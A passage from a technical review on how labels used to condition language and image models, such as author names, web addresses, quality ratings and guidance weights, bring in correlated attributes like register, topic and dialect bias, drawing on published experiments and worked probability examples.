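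Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues conclude that UAR mostly captures style, but they doubt that anyone can separate style from content completely. They know of no way to remove all the content from a document while keeping its style, so their masked training texts probably still contained some information about the topic. SBERT's drop in performance under paraphrasing suggests that a representation of meaning also contains some style. They add that some aspects of writing probably belong to both style and content.

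None of these experiments separates manner from register. Masking leaves pronouns, auxiliary verbs and sentence structure in place, and academic and informal prose differ in all of these. A paraphraser can change the register along with the author's personal habits. Most of the categories in the style collection, such as lyrics and transcribed speech, are closer to registers than to individual manners. One result hints that manner and register can be separated. The team trained versions of UAR on about 100,000, one million and five million Reddit users, and the versions trained on more users were better at recognizing individuals but worse at recognizing broad styles.

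Methods designed to find topics have the opposite problem. A topic model groups words that tend to occur together, and users hope that each group corresponds to a subject. Thompson and Mimno (2018), in *Authorless Topic Models*, found that 30% to 50% of the groups were highly correlated with metadata such as the author, regardless of model size. They could predict which words were responsible, and leaving out some occurrences of those words greatly reduced the correlation without making the models worse. So at least some of this mixing can be removed, although their method targets subjects rather than manner of writing.

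### Keeping the topic constant

Wegmann and colleagues controlled for topic during training. Each example contained three Reddit comments, two by one author and one by somebody else, and the network had to pick out the pair. The other author's comment came from the same conversation, from the same subreddit or from anywhere. A network trained with comments from anywhere scored 77% on tests built the same way, but only 59% when the other authors' comments in the test all came from the same conversation, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained on same-conversation examples scored between 68% and 70% on every test.

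Wegmann and colleagues then tested whether the network would match sentences by style rather than content. Given a sentence, it had to choose between a second sentence in the same style about something else and a paraphrase in a different style. The language model they started from chose the matching style 5% of the time. Training raised this to 24% with comments from anywhere, 32% with comments from the same subreddit, and 42% with comments from the same conversation. Even 42% is below chance, but the test is hard because the paraphrase usually shares many words with the original sentence.

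The 42% also combines very different results for different features. The best network chose the matching style 69% of the time when the styles differed in formality, 24% when they differed in complexity and 4% when they differed in the use of contractions. Keeping the topic constant therefore brought out formality more than anything else, which doesn't help a user who wants the author's manner without the formality. Some differences in content also remain. If one person in a conversation writes "my husband" and another writes "my wife", a network can tell them apart without learning anything about style.

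Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, used artificial examples. They had the language model GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as the active voice, with the feature present in one sentence and absent or rarer in the other. A network trained only on these pairs chose style over content 31% of the time. The main version, StyleDistance, also learned from the Reddit comments that Wegmann and colleagues had used, and it scored 29%. Wegmann and colleagues' own model scored 22%, and LUAR, which has the same design as UAR, scored 3%. (These averages give five features equal weight, while questions about formality and complexity dominate the 42% above.)

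This design could in principle teach a network to separate formality from an author's other habits, because each pair is meant to differ in one feature. Patel and colleagues count formal tone as a style feature, alongside humour and positive sentiment, but they admit that the line between style and content is unclear for features such as sarcasm. They hope that simple features will combine into complex ones such as a "professorial style". When they left the tested features out of training, the score fell from 31% to 22%, and to 18% when they also left out related features.

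It is unclear how much of an author's identity remains once a representation ignores content. Gupta and Ishihara compared pairs of Amazon reviews in a collection where no author reviewed two products in the same category. Two reviews by the same author were more similar than two by different authors 96% of the time with LUAR, and 88% of the time with Wegmann and colleagues' model. Picking one author out of 50 is much harder. In the EDITORS experiments, StyleDistance identified the right news writer only 8% of the time, while a language model fine-tuned on the same writers was right 67% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of content that helps identify authors.

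Software can reduce the influence of topic on a measure of style, but these experiments don't show that it can remove the influence of register, so the evidence supports a weaker premise than the argument needs.

### Authors who appear in one setting

The third premise fails for many authors, because the available texts all come from one setting. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, the samples and the new texts always shared a genre, so a model given someone's emails wrote more emails. The researchers did not test writing across genres because they lacked collections in which the same person writes in several. Gupta and Ishihara changed the product category between the sample and the new text, but both were Amazon reviews. These experiments therefore test whether a model can apply an author's style to a new subject, but not whether it can write in a new genre, such as a letter based on a logician's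 papers.

A model could partly separate A's style from the academic setting by learning from other authors how academic prose becomes informal, then making the same change to A's prose. This works for conventions that a setting imposes on everyone, such as reference lists, but not for how individuals differ when they write informally. If A turns terse in emails while most people turn chatty, a model that applies the usual change will make A's emails chatty.

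Researchers who write both papers and forum posts would make a direct test possible. An experimenter could give a model only one researcher's papers and have it write forum posts on subjects the researcher had also discussed there. Comparing these with the real posts would show which habits the model had carried over correctly.

### How well models imitate a manner

An attribution classifier that has learned an author's usual subjects will rate a model's text as more like the author's when it covers those subjects. *Catch Me If You Can?* shows how large this effect can be. Models wrote from a summary of a real text, either with five samples of the author's writing or with none. For articles by 50 journalists, the classifier ranked the right author in its top five for 87.7% of the texts Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote without samples. The researchers attribute such results largely to overlapping topics.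 Samples raised the figure to 92.2%, close to the 94.9% the classifier reached on the journalists' own articles, so there was little room for a larger gain. On blogs, samples raised the figure from 19.6% to 44.3%, which is better evidence of imitation.

Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made attribution worse. Averaged over three models from 2024 and early 2025, the attribution rate for emails fell from 69% to 36%. The researchers suggest that samples on a single subject show too little of an author's range.

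Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, used neutral summaries too, and showed why they matter. When the prompt was the first sentence of the real post, a judge (another language model) accepted 50% of the texts as the target author's work, even though the writing model had no other information about the author. With summaries, it accepted 22%. The experiment covered 50 bloggers and four ways of prompting Qwen 3 32B, a fairly small open model. The table compares the results with real posts, using LUAR similarity, the share of five style traits that the judge found in each text, and the share of texts it accepted. (A longer paper, Sawant's *PersonalBench* (2026), describes the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.)

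| Text compared with the target author | LUAR similarity | Traits found | Accepted as same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no information about the author | 0.484 | 38% | 22% |
| Generated from five sample posts | 0.508 | 43% | 31% |
| Generated from a written style profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% |
| Generated from samples, with other authors as contrast | 0.494 | 45% | 36% |
| Real posts by other bloggers | 0.626 | 39% | 7% |
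| Real posts by the target author | 0.756 | 43% | 30% |

The generated posts scored lower than a random blogger's posts on LUAR's measure of similarity to the target author. Five samples closed only about 9% of the gap between a model with no information and the real author. The judge is unreliable, since it accepted just 30% of the authors' own posts. Texts written from a style profile also showed more of the author's "traits" than the author's own posts did. Sawant explains that a language model produced both the profile and the list of traits in much the same way.

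The low LUAR scores may partly reflect a general machine style. Sawant argues against this explanation because LUAR still scored generated texts with the same target as more similar than texts with different targets 92% of the time. However, the summaries came from the target authors' own posts, so texts with the same target also shared that author's subjects. Patel and colleagues found that LUAR responds strongly to content, so the 92% probably overstates how well the model imitated the target authors' styles.

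Larger and newer models also did poorly in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, which used LUAR as well. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the author's reviews was below the threshold that best separates same-author from different-author pairs. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%, and the other three models in none. The task was easier than usual because they had picked the 100 most consistent reviewers from a pool of 2,144.

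Much of Gemini's success came from copying, which scores well as style imitation on a test that only measures distance from the author's writing. With a simple prompt, 743 of its sentences matched the samples exactly, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same people. A more detailed prompt with a strong instruction not to copy still produced 690. Sometimes the model changed only the subject, so that "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" became a sentence about convincing "the developers".

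Wang and colleagues scored style, content and copying separately, using literary authors from Project Gutenberg. GPT-4, a model from 2023, followed the requested content almost perfectly but scored only 11 out of 100 for style. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 44 for style and 60 for content. EDITORS, which suppresses some of the internal activity associated with content while the model learns the authors, gave 55 and 68. Suppressing more of that activity improved the content score and left the style score roughly where it was, which suggests that some of an author's usual content can go without taking the recognizable style with it. (Automatic classifiers did the scoring, and they may respond to subject too.)

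An extra round of training on the authors' original passages lowered EDITORS' content score from 68 to 39 and raised a measure of overlap with the training texts from 27 to 46. The style score didn't reflect either change, staying about the same at 54.

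## How training and sampling strengthen a correlation

A model conditioned on A's name can produce a higher or lower share of academic text than the 90% in the two-author corpus. Some of the difference arises in training, especially when the data fit more than one meaning of the label. The rest arises during sampling, when a setting such as guidance gives the label extra weight.

### Labels with two possible meanings

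Suppose that every text by author A is academic and every text by author B is informal. The data then fit either reading of the label "A", as the author or as the register, so what the model learns the label to mean depends on which feature it picks up more easily.

An experiment from August 2026 tested which of two correlated features a model learns when either one is enough to separate two classes. The experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to sort passages into such classes. In one test, the first class was computer code with Spanish text and the second was English prose. They then gave the model the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language, so it had learned to tell Spanish from English rather than code from prose.

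They repeated this for 37 features of text, including formal register, hedging, jargon, capital letters and lying. The features formed 663 usable pairs, and each pair could be correlated in either direction, which made 1,326 contests. Another language model wrote most of the passages. Both classes drew their topics from the same pool, so a passage's topic couldn't indicate its class.

The result of a contest between features i and j is a number D(i, j). It is the average, over the two missing combinations, of the log-odds by which the model's answers follow i rather than j. The experimenters found that they could predict D fairly well by giving each feature a single strength s:

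D(i, j) ≈ s(i) − s(j)

As with chess ratings, each feature has one number for its strength, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected margin. To test the formula, the experimenters left out one pair of features at a time, fitted the strengths to all the other pairs and predicted which feature would win in the missing pair. With fine-tuned models, they predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs. Features that mark a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, flattery and harmful advice were among the weakest.

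The experimenters also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that draw one straight boundary through a model's internal activations. Here the formula predicted 96.5% of winners, and geometry explains why. Suppose one feature shifts a passage's average activation by u or −u, and the other shifts it by v or −v. The two training classes then centre on u + v and −(u + v), so the probe scores passages along the direction u + v. A passage with a missing combination, at u − v, gets the score

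(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|²

The cross terms cancel, and the probe tracks whichever feature shifts the activations more. The size of this shift is a much worse predictor of which feature prevails in fine-tuning, which can change the activations themselves.

According to the additive formula, reversing the correlation should make no difference. It made little for most pairs of features, but for some it changed which feature the model learned. For example, the model learned mood when trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but confidence when trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones. Most of these exceptions involved features whose activations were more correlated with each other, although such features didn't always produce one. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned,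 and about 40% of these runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

When the prompt named the intended feature, fine-tuned models relied on it more in the large majority of cases, though they relied less on some of the strongest features when these were named. Probes barely changed. In one version, the prompt told the model to sort passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Inoculation prompting is a related method that names an unwanted behaviour during training.

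These contests tested classifiers rather than generators. A classifier must assign one label to a text, so two features can favour different labels. A generator is given the label and can produce both features at once, so under A's name it will produce A's manner and academic register together. The ambiguity only shows when a user requests a combination missing from the data, such as informal text by A. The experimenters did test some generated behaviour, by training the model to reply cheerfully to one class of passage and gloomily to the other. For pairs of features with a clear winner, the replies always depended on the same feature that the classifier had followed. But the competing features were still in the model's input rather than its output.

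The experimenters are about 80% confident in their overall account, but they think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong. An AI system did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The experimenters are most concerned about the machine-written passages.

### Topic and register in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one author's papers exposes it to their subject, register and facts all at once, but the model learns these at different speeds. Zhang and Wu (2024) measured this in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million abstracts from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. They use "style" to mean academic as opposed to casual writing, which corresponds to register here.

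To separate the factors, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts several times, changing one factor and keeping the others. One version was casual, one was a rap, one was about a non-medical subject and one contained false facts. If two texts have the same content but different registers, their probabilities under the model reveal how much more likely it considers one register than the other:

log p(x_academic) − log p(x_casual)

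Averaging over all the pairs reduces the effect of peculiarities in individual abstracts. Human judges found that about 95% of the rewrites followed the instructions.

During fine-tuning, the models' prior probabilities for a biomedical topic and an academic register, meaning the probabilities they assigned before seeing any of the text, rose steadily. Rap lost more probability than casual prose, which is closer to an abstract. The models' knowledge of the facts also rose, but this accounted for only a small part of their improvement on new abstracts, and most of it came from expecting the right topic and register.

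The shift was greatest in about the first ten tokens of a text, where the models learned it from between 1,000 and 10,000 abstracts. An academic opening then carries over into the rest of the text. A user who supplies an informal opening avoids the largest part of the shift. From about the hundredth token on, the shift was much weaker, but it applied at every step and kept growing with more training.

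Adjusting about 0.02% of a model's parameters changed its priors for topic and register roughly as much as adjusting all of them, while learning facts from a large training set required adjusting far more than 0.02%. A higher learning rate, which means larger adjustments at each step of training, increased the bias towards the training topic and register without teaching the model more facts.

The biases in topic and register were largely independent. Zhang and Wu found that the preference for biomedical topics grew in much the same way on academic and casual text. So if someone fine-tunes a model on an author's papers, correcting the subject of its output will probably not correct the register.

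Zhang and Wu did not measure an author's individual manner, so it isn't clear whether a model learns manner as quickly as register or as slowly as facts. They compared the models before and after training but did not compare generated text with the abstracts, so the shifts show that the models learned quickly but not whether they exaggerated what they learned. The models date from 2019 and 2023, and the largest training set contained fewer than a billion tokens. The rewrites only approximately separate style from content.

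### Guidance

By Bayes' rule, the conditional distribution is proportional to a product of two factors:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The first factor is the probability of the text when the model has no label. The second is the probability that the label is a, judging from the text alone. Guidance raises the second factor to a power w:

p_w(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)^w

With w = 0 the label has no effect, and w = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Larger values give more weight to texts from which the label is easiest to identify.

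In the two-author corpus, half of all texts are academic. Suppose that the register is the only clue to the author. An academic text is then by A with probability 0.9, and an informal text with probability 0.1. The two registers are equally common, so p(x) cancels out, and the academic share under A's name is

0.9^w / (0.9^w + 0.1^w)

This gives 90% academic text for w = 1, 0.81/0.82 or 98.8% for w = 2, and 0.729/0.730 or 99.9% for w = 3. Each unit increase in w multiplies the odds of academic against informal text by nine. The share of informal texts falls from one in ten to one in 82 and then to one in 730, and the leakage score L rises from 0.8 to 0.976 and then to 0.997.

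The increase is smaller if the text contains other clues. Suppose A has a favourite phrase, which appears in 90% of A's texts and 10% of B's, whatever the register. An informal text with that phrase is as likely to be by A as by B, so guidance penalizes it less. If A's manner is so distinctive that every text identifies its author, p(a|x) is 1 for all of A's texts, so raising it to a power has no effect.

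| Guidance weight w | Register is the only clue | Register and one turn of phrase | Author always recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 94.9% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.3% | 90% |

Guidance therefore exaggerates the register most for authors the model identifies mainly by register. A user who raises the guidance weight to make the output sound more like A may get more citations instead.

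Chai and colleagues used a formula of this kind, with a weight of 3.5, to write search advertisements in a requested category. Their classifier assigned 83.3% of the advertisements to the requested category, compared with 68.1% when they specified the category with a control code alone. But a measure of word overlap with real advertisements fell from 27.8 to 23.2, close to the 22.9 for a model with no category label. They didn't record which other attributes had changed.

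Many systems apply guidance without a classifier. Since p(a|x) is proportional to p(x|a)/p(x), the formula can also be written as

p_w(x|a) ∝ p(x) · (p(x|a) / p(x))^w

One model can supply both probabilities if it has learned to write with and without the label. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained such a model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by putting labels for topic and format in front of 90% of its training documents. At each step of generation, they take the scores of all the tokens without the label and add w times the difference that the label makes. (The scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant.)

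This method rescales the probabilities after every token, so it doesn't exactly reproduce the formula for whole texts. The 98.8% figure still holds if the first token determines the register, and Zhang and Wu's results suggest that much of that choice happens early. Fan and colleagues warn that the guided probabilities no longer faithfully represent the model's uncertainty.

In one example, the label is "Fashion & Beauty" in the format of a personal blog, and the prompt asks why Julius Caesar was assassinated. Without the label, the model writes that Caesar was trying to become king. With ordinary conditioning, it writes that his assassins feared for their power, then describes what Roman men wore. With a weight of w = 2, it gives the cause as "his taste in makeup", and with w = 4, as too much jewellery. The label specifies a subject and a format, but at the higher weights it also changes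 the facts in the answer.

When the label was the web address of a medical news site, the guided model generated text that placed the discovery of insulin in Paris instead of Toronto. These are single samples from a small model, which also makes errors without guidance. At a moderate weight of 1.5, guidance improved continuations about history, which GPT-4o rated for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The average rating was 7.15 out of 10 with guidance and 5.23 with ordinary conditioning. The labels in that comparison matched the subject of the prompt.

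### How much amplification researchers have measured

An image experiment separates the effects of training and guidance most clearly. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits, where the share of red images ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. With guidance off (w = 1), the generated shares differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points, so training had reproduced the correlation with almost no amplification. The gap widened as w increased, mostly at low weights. The two-author calculation follows the same pattern, since raising w from 1 to 2 adds 8.8 points and raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 1.1.

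The same researchers also guided their model with a classifier trained on data in which the colour shares of every digit were swapped, and this pushed the colours in the opposite direction. In the two-author example, suppose an ordinary model of A's writing, which is 90% academic, is guided by a classifier trained on a corpus where A is the informal author. The academic share falls to 50% at w = 2 and 10% at w = 3. The direction of the change depends on what the guiding classifier associates with the label, which need not match the model's own training data.

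Other measurements suggest larger effects. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports that a conditional diffusion model learned and amplified a strong correlation in its training data, and uses the resulting images to help train less biased classifiers. The method includes guidance, which could account for some of the amplification.

The strength of the correlation also depends on sampling settings other than guidance, such as the number of steps in which a diffusion model removes noise. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), images of digits and faces showed a weaker correlation than the training data when generated with few steps, and a stronger one with many. The correlation also grew with the number of steps in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

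In the same experiments, very strong guidance (a weight of 12) made the model exaggerate the usual pairing for the digits 0 to 5, but produce it too rarely for 6 to 8 and never for 9. The simple formula doesn't explain these drops, since it predicts that the usual pairing becomes steadily more common for every label as guidance increases.

Two other papers suggest why. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that strong guidance moves samples away from the region where two classes overlap. For the two authors, that region contains A's informal texts, which are the most easily mistaken for B's. *What does guidance do?* (2024) found that large weights can push samples outside the range of the training data. The exact formula cannot do this, because a text with p(x) = 0 keeps probability zero at any weight, but a trained model only approximates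 p(x), and guidance multiplies its errors.

### Combining conditions learned separately

A user who wants informal text by A can give the model both labels together, if it has learned from texts that carry both. Otherwise it is tempting to combine what the model knows about each label separately:

p(x|a, z) ∝ p(x|a) · p(x|z) / p(x)

The formula above is correct if the author and the register are independent given the text, meaning that someone who has read the text learns nothing more about the author from being told the register. By Bayes' rule, p(x|a, z) is proportional to p(x) · p(a, z|x). Independence given the text lets us write p(a, z|x) as p(a|x) · p(z|x), and applying Bayes' rule to each factor gives the formula.

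A complete text may reveal its register so clearly that this condition holds, even though author and register are correlated in the corpus. But a language model has to choose each token using only part of the text. At the beginning, the register is still uncertain, and knowing it would help a lot in identifying the author.

Suppose 80% of academic texts and 20% of informal ones open with a hedge such as "arguably", whoever wrote them. A's informal texts should then open with a hedge 20% of the time. In the two-author corpus, 74% of A's texts do (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), along with 20% of informal texts and 50% of all texts. The formula gives a hedged opening a weight of 0.74 × 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.296, and any other opening a weight of 0.26 × 0.80 / 0.50 = 0.416. The share of hedged openings is therefore 0.296/0.712, or about 42%, which is about twice the correct 20%. A's name should not affect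 hedging once the request specifies informal text, but the formula raises the share because most of A's texts are academic.

If A and B had each written half of their texts in each register, the same calculation would give exactly 20%. If A had written only academic texts, it would give 50%. The formula would then give a certain-looking answer for a combination that isn't in the data, and that answer would be a compromise between the two registers.

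Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested this in *CoInD* with diffusion models and digits in ten colours. They asked for particular pairs of digit and colour, either by giving a model both labels together or by combining the separate conditions afterwards. They then used classifiers to check whether each image had both attributes.

| Pairs in the training data | Labels given together | Conditions combined afterwards |
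|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All present, some less common | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some missing (tested on those) | 33.14% | 7.40% |

When every pair occurred in training, giving both labels together worked almost perfectly, even when some pairs were more common than others. This suggests that users can get the register they want by naming it along with the author, provided the author wrote in both registers. When pairs were missing from training, the result was much worse than Ficler and Goldberg's for film reviews, where the model usually followed both labels. The attributes, models and tests all differ, so the two results don't show that images are harder than text.

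Gaudi and colleagues attribute the failures to dependencies in the training data that the models had learned as if they were real. Training a separate model for each attribute didn't solve the problem, because a model that learns only about digits is still trained on images of each digit in its usual colours. This approach succeeded 82.6% of the time when some attribute pairs were less common in the training data, and 10.9% of the time when some were missing.

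They also trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included smiling women, unsmiling women and unsmiling men, but no smiling men. When given the labels "smiling" and "male" together, a standard model produced a smiling man only 2.5% of the time, according to the classifiers. When the researchers increased the weight of the smile condition for male faces, the standard methods also added long hair and earrings, because every smiling face in the training set belonged to a woman. Likewise, if an author's texts are all academic, a higher weight on the author's name will strengthen everything that sets those texts apart, including their academic style.

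### Semantic leakage

Words in a prompt can affect other parts of the output even if nobody meant them as labels. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* When they told GPT-4o that a man likes yellow and asked for his job, it answered that he drives a school bus. In other examples, a man who likes koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food, and a story about a child named Coral took place by the sea.

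To measure the effect, they wrote 109 prompts, each containing a concept such as "koalas", and paired each with a control prompt that left the concept out. A pair scored 1 if the answer to the full prompt was closer in meaning to the concept than the answer to the control prompt was, 0 if it was further away, and 0.5 if the two tied. The leak rate is the average score, and 50% means no leakage.

All 13 models tested had leak rates above 50%. On the similarity measure used for most comparisons, the rates ranged from 66.8% to 78.1%, with GPT-4o at 76.9%. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also judged a sample of the answers. For the largest Llama 3 model, their judgements gave a rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures. The effect also appeared in Chinese and Hebrew, and in prompts that began in another language and ended in English.

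The leak rate counts how often mentioning a concept moved the answer closer to it, however slightly, so a rate of 75% doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers were strange. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger connection than one would expect in natural text, but their test only compares two prompts and doesn't measure natural text. In real writing, a mention of koalas also makes eucalyptus more likely. The test therefore shows that models carry associations into answers where they don't belong, but not whether those associations are stronger than in the training data.

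Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, leaked more than the models they came from. For the smaller Llama 3 model, the rate rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. It rose for all the other Llama models too, although for one Llama model the increase was not statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that tuning rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and "eucalyptus leaves" seems more specific than "pizza".

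Llama models also generally leaked more at lower temperatures, but Gonen and colleagues found no clear trend for the GPT models. Temperature, T, is a sampling setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Suppose the first token of a text under A's name determines whether its register is academic, and the model gives the academic option a probability of 0.9. A temperature of 0.5 raises the academic share to 98.8%, the same as guidance with w = 2. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so every text is academic. Lowering the temperature strengthens any majority, whether or not the label caused it.

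Later studies differ on how model size affects leakage. Smilga's *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) found leakage in all four sizes of Qwen2.5 it tested. The smaller models tended to leak less, but the second-largest usually leaked most. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), leakage fell with size among Llama models without instruction tuning, from 0.83 to 0.69 on one set of prompts and from 0.75 to 0.65 on another. The two studies used different model families and stages of training, so size alone may not determine how much a model leaks. The Llama study also measured whether a prompt's emotional tone carries over into unrelated text, and found that negative wording generally leaked more than positive wording. This result is more relevant to authors because tone is closer to register than a topic like koalas is.

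Telling a model to suppress an association may not work either. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gives a model a secret, tells it to hide the secret and has it write a creative text about something else. A second model then tries to tell from the text which of two candidates was the secret. The paper reports signs of a rebound when the model is told to hide the secret actively, much as people who are told not to think of something find it harder to avoid thinking of it. The secrets weren't registers, but a user who asks for a speech by A that "must not sound academic" also puts the unwanted attribute into the prompt.

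## Labels chosen for what they are correlated with

Some labels are useful only because of what they are correlated with. Someone who puts "wikipedia.org" in front of a prompt wants text that is factual, polite and well edited, as most text from that address is, and rarely cares where it would be published. Labels for quality, exceptional work and high reward have the same purpose. These labels also bring in unwanted attributes, just as an author's name can bring in an academic register that the user never wanted.

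### Web addresses before training text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used web addresses to make training more efficient. For the first 90% of training, their method, MeCo, puts the domain name of the source, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The training penalty covers only the document, so the model doesn't have to learn to predict addresses. The last 10% leaves the addresses out so that the model also works without them. A model trained with addresses throughout but tested without them scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model that never had addresses.

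A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens of text, averaged 56.7% on ten sets of test questions. Ordinary training gave 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo used a third less data. MeCo scored five points higher on one set but slightly lower on three others, and each result comes from a single training run. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes also worked, so Gao and colleagues conclude that addresses help mainly by marking which documents belong together.

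A user can also put a web address in front of a prompt. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 texts from the prompt en.wikipedia.org alone, and a classifier rated these as less toxic than texts written without an address. The effect was larger for MeCo than for an ordinary model. But the prompt didn't fix the subject, so some of the improvement may come from writing about topics like rivers and railway stations rather than from writing more politely about people. The address probably also brings in an encyclopedic register, which, like an academic one, would be wrong for a wedding speech.

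Even an invented address can help. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each set of questions, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and this raised MeCo's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%. No training document came from these sites, so the model was presumably relying on words like "fact" and "quiz", which also occur in real addresses. In a separate test without example questions, the address of a real trivia site, www.factmonster.com, raised the score on common-sense questions from 54.7% to 60.9%. (Gao and colleagues' introduction credits a gain of this size to the invented quiz address, but their results list it under the real one.) The address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered scores on all four sets of questions in that test by 0.6 to 2.9 points, so a user who wanted only the forum's rudeness would also get more wrong answers.

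### When source labels fail

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages to find out when such labels help (*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*). A program built each string of symbols in five steps, using one of two sets of rules at each step, so there were 32 possible grammars. A label before the string showed which rules had been used at some or all of the steps. Half of the training strings had a label, and the others had blanks in its place. In the test, the model had to complete a string from its start, without a label. The table shows how often the result was grammatical.

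| Steps stated in the training labels | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Detailed labels badly hurt performance on the shortest prompts, while labels for one or three steps mostly helped on longer prompts. A model given a label doesn't have to infer the source, so training with labels teaches it less about how to do so. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by showing that, given five symbols, probes on the models trained with three-step and five-step labels identified the grammar no better than chance. On average, training with labels improved next-token prediction only when the test also supplied labels.

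Prompt length also mattered on real text. When the prompt contained five worked examples, models that Fan and colleagues trained with full web addresses matched, after 60 billion tokens, an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. When the prompt had no examples, the fully trained models scored 46.9% if trained with addresses and 46.7% if not. Topic labels, format labels and quality scores with a few levels didn't speed up training. Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because their data, models and test software were different.

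A follow-up from some of the same researchers changed part of this picture. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that quality scores did speed up training if they were at least ten times finer, and by about as much as addresses did. Detailed topic descriptions helped too. Using addresses and fine quality scores together gave no further gain. They also split the address into parts. The domain name alone gave an average of 47.2%, the rest of the address 46.9% and the full address 47.7%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. The end of an address often summarizes the page, so a model trained on full addresses learns to expect a subject as well as a source. More specific labels therefore tell the model more, but they also give the user more correlated attributes to worry about. (All these differences are about a point or less, on models with 1.5 billion parameters.)

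Developers of larger models also use such labels. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, describes placing the content type, language, domain and source before each training text. In *MAPLE* (2026), region labels lowered perplexity on text from each continent tested. A region label is probably correlated with spelling, dialect and local subjects, so a user who chooses a British label only for the spelling may also get text about British politics.

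Castillo and colleagues label text by its features rather than its source. Their larger model has a vocabulary of 844 features, extracted from the internal activations of another model. The label for each stretch of text lists some features that are present and some that are absent, so a user can request one feature and the absence of another. But the label leaves many features unstated, and these can still be correlated with the ones the user names.

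### Dialect in toxicity labels

A label for harmless text can be no more accurate than the judgements used to assign it. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 less toxic using four methods, all of which relied on online comments that people had labelled toxic or nontoxic. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African-American English and on equivalents of those tweets in what they call White-aligned English.

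Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English tweets as on White-aligned ones. One of the detoxification methods, GeDi, works like guidance and has an adjustable strength. At the strongest setting tested, the ratio was almost 400. Another method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless White-aligned tweets but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". When the models continued the beginnings of tweets in African-American English, people found that all the detoxified models were more likely than the original to change the subject.

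Xu and colleagues give two causes. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, a labeling error that better annotation could fix. Much abuse also targets minorities, so words for these groups would be more common in toxic comments even if every label were correct. GPT-2 is too old for these figures to show how large the effect is now, but a newer model trained on the same labels could learn the same associations, because both causes are in the data.

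### Length and agreement in quality ratings

The SteerLM method uses quality ratings as labels. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, one model learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate an answer, and then rates a large set of existing answers. A language model trains on these answers with their ratings attached, and the user can then ask for an answer with, for example, the top helpfulness score of 4.

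If people rate long answers as more helpful, asking for helpfulness also makes answers longer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how strongly helpfulness correlated with other ratings in an older dataset and in its new one.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
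| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

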